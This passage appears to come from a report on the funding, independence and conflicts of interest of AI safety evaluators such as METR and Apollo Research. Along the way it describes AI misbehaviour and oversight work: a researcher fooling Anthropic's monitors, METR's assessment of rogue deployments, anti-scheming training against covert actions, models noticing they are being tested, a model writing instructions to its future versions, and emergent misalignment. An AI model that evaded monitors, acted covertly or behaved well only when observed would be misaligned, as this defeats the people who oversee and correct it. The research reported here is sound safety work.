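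India's national rules of 2025 are less consistent. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a randomised process will assign projects to auditors. But according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), plants can also hire auditors themselves, and the rules leave fees to later government guidelines.

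The fee has to cover the cost of the work, whoever pays it. In Gujarat, low audit prices were a sign that auditors were not taking all the measurements, and an AI evaluation priced far below its full cost should raise the same suspicion unless a donor is making up the difference. An evaluator's other business with the client can also affect its findings. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Accenture's other work with Anthropic creates a similar risk.

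The fee should not depend on whether the findings please the developer. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit-rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront, which made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a disappointing rating. But an evaluator paid a flat or upfront fee may still worry about the next contract. The Gujarat bonuses suggest a better rule, which is to pay an evaluator more for an accurate report, whether it is good or bad news for the developer.

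That requires someone to re-check the work. In AI, a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same checkpoint, or read a sample of the same transcripts without knowing the first team's conclusions. METR and Apollo could try this at OpenAI if their projects overlap, but they would be imperfect checks on each other because both want OpenAI to invite them back. The colleges that re-checked the Gujarat auditors' work had no such clients to lose, because they did not audit plants of that type.

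In drug trials, researchers guard against selective publication by announcing their tests before anyone knows the results. Apollo has partly done this by publishing its four claims in advance, so readers can ask why if its reports leave one out.

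## How AI safety researchers depend on companies and donors

Developers run most of the tests that they cite when they release a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) matched every evaluation in 75 *system cards*, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so came from outsiders, and the same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards. Some of these evaluators had received money from developers that they help to assess.

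A small group of foundations, companies and governments provided most of the funding for the evaluations. The researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if evaluators found their funders at random. They made this comparison because a few funders would recur even by chance.

The study could count only what developers, evaluators and funders disclosed. It probably understates the financial ties, because it would miss any fee that nobody mentioned. It would also miss any outside evaluation that a developer left out of its system card, so outsiders may do somewhat more of the testing than the study found.

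### FrontierMath

A developer may fund research on the condition that the researchers keep the funding confidential, as happened with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, paid mathematicians to write several hundred very hard problems and launched the benchmark in November 2024. The problems had to be new and unpublished so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with fewer than 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

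Some of the mathematicians learned this only after doing the work, and several said they weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, admitted that the organization should have been more open. He said its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch AI also arranged to hold back the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could check scores independently.

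The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI later tested it. That version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have let the earlier one use more computing power, so the 10% result isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated. But readers needed to know in November who had paid for the benchmark and who could see the answers, and they found out only when OpenAI was announcing its score.

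In this case OpenAI got access to Epoch AI's test, whereas most of the contracts discussed so far give researchers access to a developer's model. Epoch AI could have avoided most of the trouble by insisting from the start on the right to name its funder and on a set of solutions that the funder never sees. Neither term would have hurt OpenAI much, unless it valued the secrecy.

### What METR will and won't accept

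METR takes no fees from frontier developers, and it has become stricter about donations from their employees. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to these donations if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. In 2024, when METR received $13.6 million in contributions, that limit would have allowed almost $6.8 million from developers' employees. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation that these employees make or direct.

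The stricter rule makes sense because many of these employees own shares in the company, so a damaging report could cost them far more than they donated. The rule may also become expensive for METR in lost donations. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings. The listings would make many employees rich, including some who worry about AI risk and would be likely donors to METR. As worded, the rule doesn't cover former employees, who may still hold shares.

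For now, METR can afford to turn this money down. Its job advertisements list salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Even if 50 people each earned that much, METR's $71 million in commitments would cover their salaries for almost three years. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that the main obstacle to growth is a lack of suitable researchers rather than money. In the earlier appeal, METR had said that fundraising limited its recruitment, because developers pay so much.

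METR's new wealth could also make it less dependent on free tokens, since it could buy tokens for released models at the public price, but it would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. It would help if METR published what the free tokens are worth, because readers can't tell from the word "significant" how much losing them would harm its work.

Apollo Research takes almost the opposite approach to fees. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks clients for the market price, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so these companies can fund it only through contracts for specific work.

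A developer that pays the market price isn't doing the evaluator a favour. But if OpenAI stopped inviting them to evaluate its models, Apollo would lose income as well as access, while METR would lose access but could still pay its staff.

### What METR conceded for its Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its first *Frontier Risk Report*, about the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR assessed whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a set of agents that run by themselves without human knowledge or permission. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning. They also told METR privately how they used and monitored their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

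The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they had a week to comment on a draft. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required approval, so this was progress. But METR also lists several concessions, which limit what readers can learn:

| What METR agreed to or chose | What readers can't tell |
|---|---|
| A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information | Whether any other company took part and then withdrew |
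| Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR noted this only if it thought the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk | How much supporting detail is missing |
| METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment | How many claims it left out, and about which companies |
| METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies | Which company has the weakest safeguards |

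METR says its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. For example, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It had to agree all this with four companies at once, any of which could have refused to take part, and there was no established template for this kind of assessment.

The most serious of these concessions is that a company can leave without the public being told. Suppose five companies had joined and the one with the worst monitoring had left after reading its private report. The public report would then cover only the four better ones, and it could mislead readers even if every sentence in it were true. Drug companies produced a similar bias when they published mainly the trials in which their own product did well. There is no sign that any company left METR's pilot,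 but the agreement was designed to keep exits from being visible. An exit clause is easier to accept in a first trial than in a regular assessment. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and it could ask companies to let it name every company that starts.

METR's omission of some claims is probably less serious than it sounds, because careful researchers often drop weak or irrelevant claims. It would be a problem if METR had kept flattering claims that were equally weak. METR could test this by asking a researcher with no ties to the companies to read the omitted claims.

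METR judges that its claims and conclusions stand despite these pressures, and that the pilot was an excellent step towards a model others can copy. METR's findings give some support to the first judgement, because they were probably unwelcome to all four companies. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not very robust ones.

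METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its donors, describes how a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. METR also reported, in Anthropic's favour, that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks, so the monitors would be much harder for them to beat.

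The donor update calls the risk report the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind to date. It explains that greater access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed. It doesn't mention the silent exit, although it links to the full report, which does. Donors want to hear about successes, so a nonprofit that depends on donors has a reason to put its successes first.

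### Friends, shares and future jobs

METR also has personal ties to the companies. NPR reports that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from some developers. In one evaluation, METR disclosed that some people directly involved had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project requires against the potential for bias.

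Excluding everyone with a connection would leave few people to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts in the field have probably crossed paths during their careers. Former employees also know where a developer keeps its records and which questions its staff would rather avoid. But researchers will find it harder to write that a company's monitoring is careless if a friend runs the monitoring team, even if they disclose the friendship.

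Financial interests are easier to deal with, because people can declare and sell their shares. Apollo doesn't let anyone with a financial interest in a company evaluate it. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity and also to avoid depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

None of Anthropic's evaluators seems to meet the whole standard. Anthropic pays Faculty, and METR's team embedded at Anthropic uses the company's offices and hardware. Clubic also reports that METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. That separation protects Anthropic's secrets but does little for METR's independence, because METR as a whole still wants both the embedded work and the other collaborations to last.

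The prospect of a job at an AI company can influence researchers who have never taken a company's money. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, lists economists and philosophers who left universities in 2026 to join Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Median salaries for American professors in philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim suggests that access to the companies may attract researchers even more than pay, because outsiders can't see how they develop AI or make decisions.

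A professor on a three-year government grant may hesitate to criticise a developer that could hire them in the fourth year. Grants can reduce this temptation if they pay well or lead to a permanent post, but few university salaries can compete with those of a frontier developer. Funders could at least ask researchers to disclose any discussions about jobs with the companies they study. One member of METR's team disclosed such discussions while METR was assessing Anthropic.

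### A few large donors

Researchers who avoid company money usually depend on a small number of philanthropists. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving recommends where roughly a third of AI safety funding goes. Donors can also disappear, as happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the field lost about $32 million a year in grants. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic support for evaluators too unpredictable and small to sustain the field.

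Some organisations depend much more on a single funder than others. Coefficient Giving alone committed the $160 million behind Resolution, so a disagreement with that funder could threaten the whole organisation. METR has many supporters, including the Packard Foundation, Pew, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

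But METR's long list of supporters gives no amounts, so it could hide a heavy reliance on a few of them. In October 2024, METR announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). That was more than its total contributions for the year, so the money probably came in instalments. Several other supporters are pooled funds, which combine many people's gifts. METR's ban covers gifts that developers' employees direct to it, but as worded it might not stop them from giving to a pooled fund that then chooses METR.

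Donors also have ties to developers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Coefficient Giving previously funded OpenAI and was one of Apollo's first backers.

These connections don't show that Coefficient Giving rewards researchers for going easy on Anthropic, and Karnofsky now works for the company rather than the funder. But suppose a small group gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and finds something embarrassing about Anthropic. Its leaders may worry about how the funder's staff will react and soften the report, even if the staff would have welcomed the original. Contractors can misjudge their clients in the same way.

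*Who Funds the Watchdogs* goes too far in claiming that AI safety has none of the safeguards that protect pharmaceutical research, such as required disclosures and competing sources of funding. METR, Apollo and SecureBio all publish rules on conflicts of interest, though these rules are voluntary and deal mostly with the evaluators' own ties to companies. Readers would learn more if evaluators also disclosed their largest donors' shares in developers and any close family connections between those donors and developers.

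El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Some of METR's main funders are associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. METR also employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

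Readers could check for favouritism by comparing how METR describes similar weaknesses at Anthropic and its rivals. METR made this difficult by choosing to avoid comparisons between companies. It probably did so to keep all four participating, but it also gave up a good way to answer critics like Sacks.

### Governments and universities

Public money would make researchers less dependent on philanthropists, but governments have their own interests in AI. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, will help direct the country's $675 million Sovereign AI fund, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. If that fund invests in a company whose models the institute tests, the institute will have a reason to want that company to succeed.

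Leadership can also change quickly. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026 that the head of CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, had resigned after three months in the job. Neither example shows a politician interfering with a finding. The White House's proposal to have political appointees vet grants is a clearer threat, because researchers would have to consider what those appointees want to fund.

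Universities get money from the same companies that their researchers study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that technology companies are a major source of funding for research on the effects of technology, and that the field's rules on disclosing this money are lenient. A company gift with no conditions may still influence a department that hopes for another. Free model credits can also influence researchers, because a team that has built its experiments around one company's models must pay for access or rebuild the experiments if the credits stop. Even the Alignment Project gets some of its money from OpenAI.

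Research on social media shows how hard it can be to judge work that needs a company's cooperation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare statistical standards in two sets of studies involving Meta. In internal research on how its platforms benefit well-being, Meta accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large less than 10% of the time. Collaborations on the 2020 US election used stricter standards. One result suggested that leaving a Meta platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised its p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers treated it as not significant, though it would have met the looser standard.

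The correction was reasonable, because someone who tests dozens of outcomes will find a few apparent effects by luck. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the election research, but it shows that the choice of standard can decide whether a product appears to have an effect. A university team that needs a developer's data should publish its standards before it sees the results, whether a grant or the company pays.

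*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends building the capacity to check influential AI forecasts in several places, including universities, government, civil society and international partnerships. Spreading evaluators across institutions in the same way would help, because a minister, a donor and a developer are unlikely to object to the same finding. It would not help much if all these institutions still depended on the same three companies for access.

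### Do evaluators end up serving the companies?

Some critics think this dependence makes the whole enterprise harmful. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping* is an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI. It argues that METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute use donations and taxes to test companies' products for free, and get almost nothing in return. The companies decide who gets access, when, and what evaluators must keep secret. Evaluators then advertise the companies as partners, which makes the companies look responsible.

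The adviser reports that insiders said they couldn't publicly criticise developers without losing access to their models. This claim is hard to check because the insiders are anonymous, but it is consistent with METR's account of its own incentives. Barnes told an interviewer that nothing METR had done up to then was meaningful oversight, partly because its confidentiality agreements didn't formally permit it to raise the alarm.

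METR has since won much better publication terms, but it negotiated them with companies that can offer worse terms next time. As one reader objected in a comment beneath METR's summary of the risk report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." For this reason, the more than 200 researchers who have signed the open letter on minimum conditions for evaluators ask for protection from retaliation.

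The essay's other main complaint is that evaluations make sense only if the law stops companies from using dangerous systems, and no such law exists. According to the adviser, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. Worse, evaluators reverse the burden of proof by looking for evidence that a model is dangerous, when a company that might cause human extinction should have to prove that its work is safe.

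Several readers defended the evaluators. One pointed out that relevant laws exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and believed that evaluators had helped get some of them passed. Another argued that legislators find it easier to require outside testing when organisations that can do it are already at work. Events have partly supported this argument. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two bills on independent verification organisations in September 2026, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

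Developers have also acted on outside findings. For example, SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra was missing a safeguard, and OpenAI fixed the problem. But OpenAI was free to ignore the finding, so this doesn't fully answer the adviser, who wants evaluations to have legal consequences.

A reader replied on the burden of proof that, in countries such as Britain and the United States, an activity is legal until someone persuades legislators to restrict it. American drug regulation developed this way, with several weaker laws before a 1962 reform required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. The adviser could fairly answer that there may not be time to regulate AI through decades of gradual reform. But if campaigners have to persuade legislators, they will need evidence about particular models, much of which will come from evaluators. The UK institute says that it does not aim to declare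 any system safe.

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used even somewhat frightening findings about their models to their own advantage, for example by featuring them in system cards. Customers who read that a model is dangerously good at hacking also learn that it is very capable. The more evaluations look like part of a company's publicity, the less policymakers will trust them, even when the evaluator has done nothing wrong.

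The complaint that AI companies get free testing is correct, but they don't save much. At METR's top advertised salary, its six employees at Anthropic would cost donors about $3 million a year. Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture, and could easily pay for METR as well. Donors fund METR so that it can publish something Anthropic dislikes without losing its income.

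## Which questions get studied, and which results get used

A funder can influence what people know about AI by choosing which questions get studied, without changing the result of any study. Suppose a developer pays for 20 tests of whether its chatbot helps hackers and none of whether lonely users come to depend on it. All 20 reports may be accurate, but readers learn nothing about the second risk. Evidence from pollution audits and bond ratings doesn't help much in judging this effect, because auditors and rating agencies answer the same question whoever pays them. After researchers study a question, a developer may act on the answer, publish a follow-up or ignore it.

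### When private money replaced federal money

The best causal evidence on this comes from *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, in which Babina, He and colleagues used grant, tax and patent records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They looked for narrow federal research programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. These cuts typically happened because an agency wanted to spend more on something else that year, not because the field had run out of ideas.

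About 1,300 people got most of their research money from one of the 61 programmes that shrank. The economists compared them with 16,700 people in 210 programmes that never had such a cut. Both groups include students and support staff as well as professors. If patents rose by three per 1,000 people in the first group and by one in the second, the estimated effect of a cut would be two more patents per 1,000 people.

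People in the affected programmes lost 14% of their total funding on average. Private money replaced part of the loss, rising by 29% in fields that usually get some, though that estimate is imprecise.

| Outcome | Change after a federal cut |
|---|---|
| Working at a brand-new high-tech company | Down about 80% |
| Patents | Roughly doubled |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Basic research publications | Down 26% |
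| Publications that patents later cited | Up 29% |

New companies and patents were both rare to begin with, at about one a year for every 430 people. Later inventors tended to cite the extra patents less often and in fewer fields. More than 40% of company-owned patents belonged to a company that had funded the research, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

Private sponsors usually ask for rights over the results. In one contract that economists examined, New York University's medical school gave an unnamed company ownership of the results and agreed to treat them as the company's confidential information. Federal grants generally come with no such contract.

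The fall in total publications is the weakest of these findings because it is not statistically significant under other reasonable ways of calculating the uncertainty. The falls in basic and highly cited papers are more robust. The publication data cover only biomedicine, and "private" funders include nonprofits as well as companies.

Private sponsors may not be responsible for the whole effect, because a cut reduced people's funding as well as changing its source. But if a lack of money were the only cause, patents should have fallen too. Award length doesn't explain the difference either, since federal and private awards at these universities both lasted about three years on average, although the federal ones were larger.

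Patenting hardly changed among people whose federal grants were less than two years old when the cut came, presumably because they still had money to spend and didn't need a new sponsor. Having money left when other funding is cut is another advantage of a long grant, besides the freedom to explore.

A larger withdrawal of public money did longer-lasting damage. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) studies the US military's retreat from university research in the 1970s. Universities ended up with fewer scientists, fewer new PhDs and less research. Early-career scientists who had received military funding were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Some of them patented more, but science-based innovation in the related technologies appears to have declined overall.

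Ownership of results matters a lot in AI safety, even though patents matter little. If a developer pays for a new way to detect deception and owns the result, its models may become safer while its competitors never learn of the method. However, publications cited in patents became more common after federal funding cuts, so private money may have moved some researchers towards work that somebody wanted to use.

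### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, compared five AI companies with six leading American universities. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

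The team also searched all the papers for words related to the risks of AI products in everyday use. The table converts their counts into rates per 1,000 papers on generative AI.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |
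| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies do seem to neglect medicine and misinformation, which universities cover two to three times as much as a share of their papers. But companies publish twice as much about false statements and coding errors, which paying customers notice. Both groups largely ignore the other subjects. Together, these risks appear in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, so moving money from companies to universities would not by itself close most of the gap.

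Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. They also cite universities' lack of data, since only the companies have records of how people use their products. A professor with a five-year grant can recruit volunteers and watch them use a chatbot, but can't find out how many of its millions of users have come to depend on it. The team wants developers to give vetted researchers privacy-protected usage data, with legal protection for both sides.

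The counts are rough. A keyword search can miss a paper on emotional dependence that uses none of the chosen words, and an AI model classified which papers were about safety. The citation totals also leave out an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, while the OpenAI papers they include have fewer than 18,000 combined. Adding it would only strengthen one of the study's main findings, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

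A more serious problem is that companies don't publish everything they learn. Published AI research appears to have declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back from competitors. The companies produced the equivalent of eight papers on misinformation in five years. This could mean that hardly anyone there studies it, or that a large team does but reports only to product managers.

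### Citations to company-funded papers

The comparison of companies and universities sorts papers by where their authors work, so a professor with a grant from Google counts as academic. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) instead sorted 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funders named in the acknowledgements. The share of company-funded papers grew from less than 2% around 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end.

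| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 |
| Other funder | 25,190 | 44 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 |

The medians show a large difference, but some of the study's other figures are misleading. It describes 12% of company-funded papers as high-impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of those with none. These percentages are each group's *h-index* divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. If five identical groups merged, their h-index would rise less than fivefold, because each paper would need more citations to count. The percentage would therefore fall even though the papers were the same. This puts the two larger groups at a disadvantage.

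The study also overstates how much of the variation in citations is explained by funding type. It reports a correlation of 0.133 and treats this as 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%. The study describes company-funded research as insular, but papers in the other two groups are more strongly skewed towards citing their own group.

Companies may fund teams that already have good reputations. They also release tools that other researchers need, such as Meta's machine-learning software PyTorch, and users of these tools cite the papers that introduced them. The study also covers all of AI, not just safety, and citations don't show whether a developer changed a model. If every developer quietly adopted a safety method, the paper behind it might get fewer citations than one that researchers like to debate. Following particular projects helps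 show what happens to their results.

### Apollo and OpenAI train models against covert actions

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train models not to scheme. Current models don't pursue secret goals very coherently, so the researchers studied *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and a talk by Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, explain what they did:

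1. They built simple tasks that a model could complete only by secretly breaking a rule. The right response was to refuse and say why. Similar tasks with an honest solution kept the model from learning to refuse everything.
2. They showed OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models a short set of principles, starting with a ban on covert actions, and collected their responses. They kept the responses with honest actions and reasoning based on the principles, and trained the models to respond that way without seeing the principles.
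3. They used reinforcement learning to reward honest actions. They didn't score the reasoning at this stage, because that might have taught the models to hide bad intentions.
4. They tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from the training tasks.

After anti-scheming training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Six full-time staff spent days reading the models' reasoning to avoid counting honest confusion as deception. A looser definition would roughly double all the rates. After further training on coding, which used over 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training, covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

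The main doubt is whether the models became more honest or just better at recognising tests. After the training, o3 wrote about twice as often that it might be in a test of its alignment. When the researchers removed such remarks from a model's reasoning and let it continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. OpenAI also tried the trained model on conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, including some that might tempt a model to deceive. Deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%, so the training did not eliminate it. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two improvements aren't directly comparable.

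Apollo could not have done this project without OpenAI, which did most of the training and gave Apollo access to the models' hidden reasoning for about six months. The researchers needed that reasoning to choose good examples in the second step and to notice the remarks about tests. But the access didn't cover how OpenAI had originally trained o3. When an audience member asked how developers check the training tasks they build or buy, Hobbhahn said he didn't know.

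It isn't clear whether a contract, donors or both covered the salaries of Apollo's staff. OpenAI mentions no fee in its account, and Apollo had donations it could spend as it liked, including $2,178,700 from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research general support*).

OpenAI soon put the tests to use. It reported updated results for GPT-5, included the tests in a pilot in which developers evaluated each other's models, and renewed its partnership with Apollo. It did not announce that it had used the new training on any released model. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to future versions of itself, which showed that the problem remained.

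### Outsiders discover emergent misalignment

Another important 2025 result came from researchers who needed no special agreement with a developer. Owain Evans left the University of Oxford in 2022 to start Truthful AI in Berkeley, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). Evans and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The examples contained no statement that the code was unsafe and no instruction to be malicious.

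When the researchers then asked the model about other things, it expressed hatred of humans, admired Nazis and gave dangerous advice to a user who said only that they were bored, according to Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). The team called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way had made it behave badly in general. The effect also appeared in open-weight models, and Quanta Magazine describes models fine-tuned on other data that showed it even more often.

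Sara Hooker, who leads the research institute Cohere Labs, saw an upside. The models had apparently grouped insecure code with other harmful material from their training, which suggests they distinguish good from bad at some level, even if they don't prefer the good.

A developer could easily have run this experiment, but nobody would have written a contract for it, because the discovery was a surprise that no client could have known to ask for. Evans admitted that the team could not fully explain the result.

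The case is weaker evidence for long-term grants than it may seem. Filan (2025), who interviewed Evans, describes Truthful AI as a nonprofit, but nonprofits' funding ranges from five-year grants to small donations. The project clearly needed a developer willing to sell fine-tuning and the freedom to choose its own question. If OpenAI had closed its fine-tuning service, the team could have found the effect only in open-weight models, and the result might have been easier for OpenAI to dismiss.

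OpenAI's researchers published their own study of emergent misalignment in June 2025, four months after its discovery. The study shows that OpenAI took the result seriously, but not that the company changed how it trains its products. Apollo's project had a more visible effect, since OpenAI began using the new tests almost immediately.

Universities may be unable to compete with companies at building models, which takes enormous computing power. But Evans and colleagues made a basic discovery about a leading company's model without seeing its weights, and a university group with the same idea could have done it too. Chesterman and Loy (2026) are more pessimistic about what outsiders can do. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that universities cannot compete with companies at the technological frontier and should concentrate on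 judging the quality of research and keeping it trustworthy.

### Do grants pay for basic research and contracts for applied research?

It is only partly true that grants fund basic research and contracts fund applied research. In the records that Babina and colleagues used, biomedical papers with mostly federal funding were more basic on average than those with mostly private funding. But they also note that across American research, basic research makes up essentially the same share of federal funding as of other funding, partly because private funders often pay for basic research on practical problems.

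AI safety has many exceptions, with donors and governments funding applied work and developers' money supporting fundamental research. Donors fund METR, where a researcher did highly applied work, spending weeks trying to fool Anthropic's monitors. The US government's AI Forge gives universities one-year grants to work on problems that companies helped to identify. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project helps to pay for economic theory. Apollo Research sells evaluations to developers, but *Scheming research* describes Apollo's work on the causes of scheming as fundamental. In July 2026, Apollo published evidence that when developers train their products with reinforcement learning, the models become more inclined to do whatever they think will earn a reward.

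Even the project with OpenAI was partly basic research. Its practical aim was to reduce covert actions, but an experiment that removed remarks about tests from a model's reasoning also answered a general question about why models behave well when they are observed.

A contract is a better fit when a client could describe the result in advance and researchers need a developer's help to get it. For example, a contract could easily specify a study of whether a particular kind of training reduces covert actions in o3, and only OpenAI could supply o3. A proof that honest training works meets neither condition, so it suits a grant.

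Some questions take a long time to answer and require a developer's help. Hobbhahn, for example, wants a science of when scheming arises. Researchers would vary training conditions, such as how many tasks reward cheating, until they could look at a new training task and predict whether it would encourage a model to scheme. Hobbhahn thinks the field is very far from this. Researchers can begin with open-weight models, but they would need to see developers' own training tasks to test whether their predictions hold for them. A typical grant would not give them this access, and a typical contract would end after a few months.

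## Arrangements that separate payment from access

A research team can get several years of funding from one source and access to a developer's records through another. Donors, a group of companies or a government could pay the salaries, while an agreement or a law could give the team access.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the researchers | What compels access | Who controls publication |
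|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core grant plus unpaid access agreement | Donors | The developer decides whom to admit | Nothing beyond the agreement | The researchers, apart from agreed redactions |
| Company-financed fund with separate management | Developers and foundations | The fund's manager | Nothing | The fund's rules; the AI Safety Fund promised public results |
| Levy or pooled fee | Developers, by a formula | The fund | Nothing, unless a law adds a duty | The fund's rules |
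| Government institute that commissions outsiders | Taxpayers | The institute | Voluntary agreements at present | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
| Licensed verifier | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | A law, if it makes verification compulsory | Often the developer, which receives the report |

Developers usually pay licensed verifiers, so this arrangement separates payment from access the least. Legislators have nevertheless done more to promote it than to promote any of the others.

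### A core grant and an access agreement

METR's work at Anthropic is unpaid, but an evaluator under this arrangement still depends on invitations. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

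A grant protects a team best when the team also has work that doesn't depend on developers. Buck, of Redwood Research, writes that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them all would be unfortunate but wouldn't threaten its existence. Losing those relationships would threaten a group that exists only to test unreleased models, however much grant funding it has.

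A developer may also contribute a lot of money to work it doesn't formally fund. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. That is almost as much as the $450,000 full cost of the hypothetical six-month contract for four researchers. A donor who wants an investigation free of company money has to budget for tokens as well as salaries.

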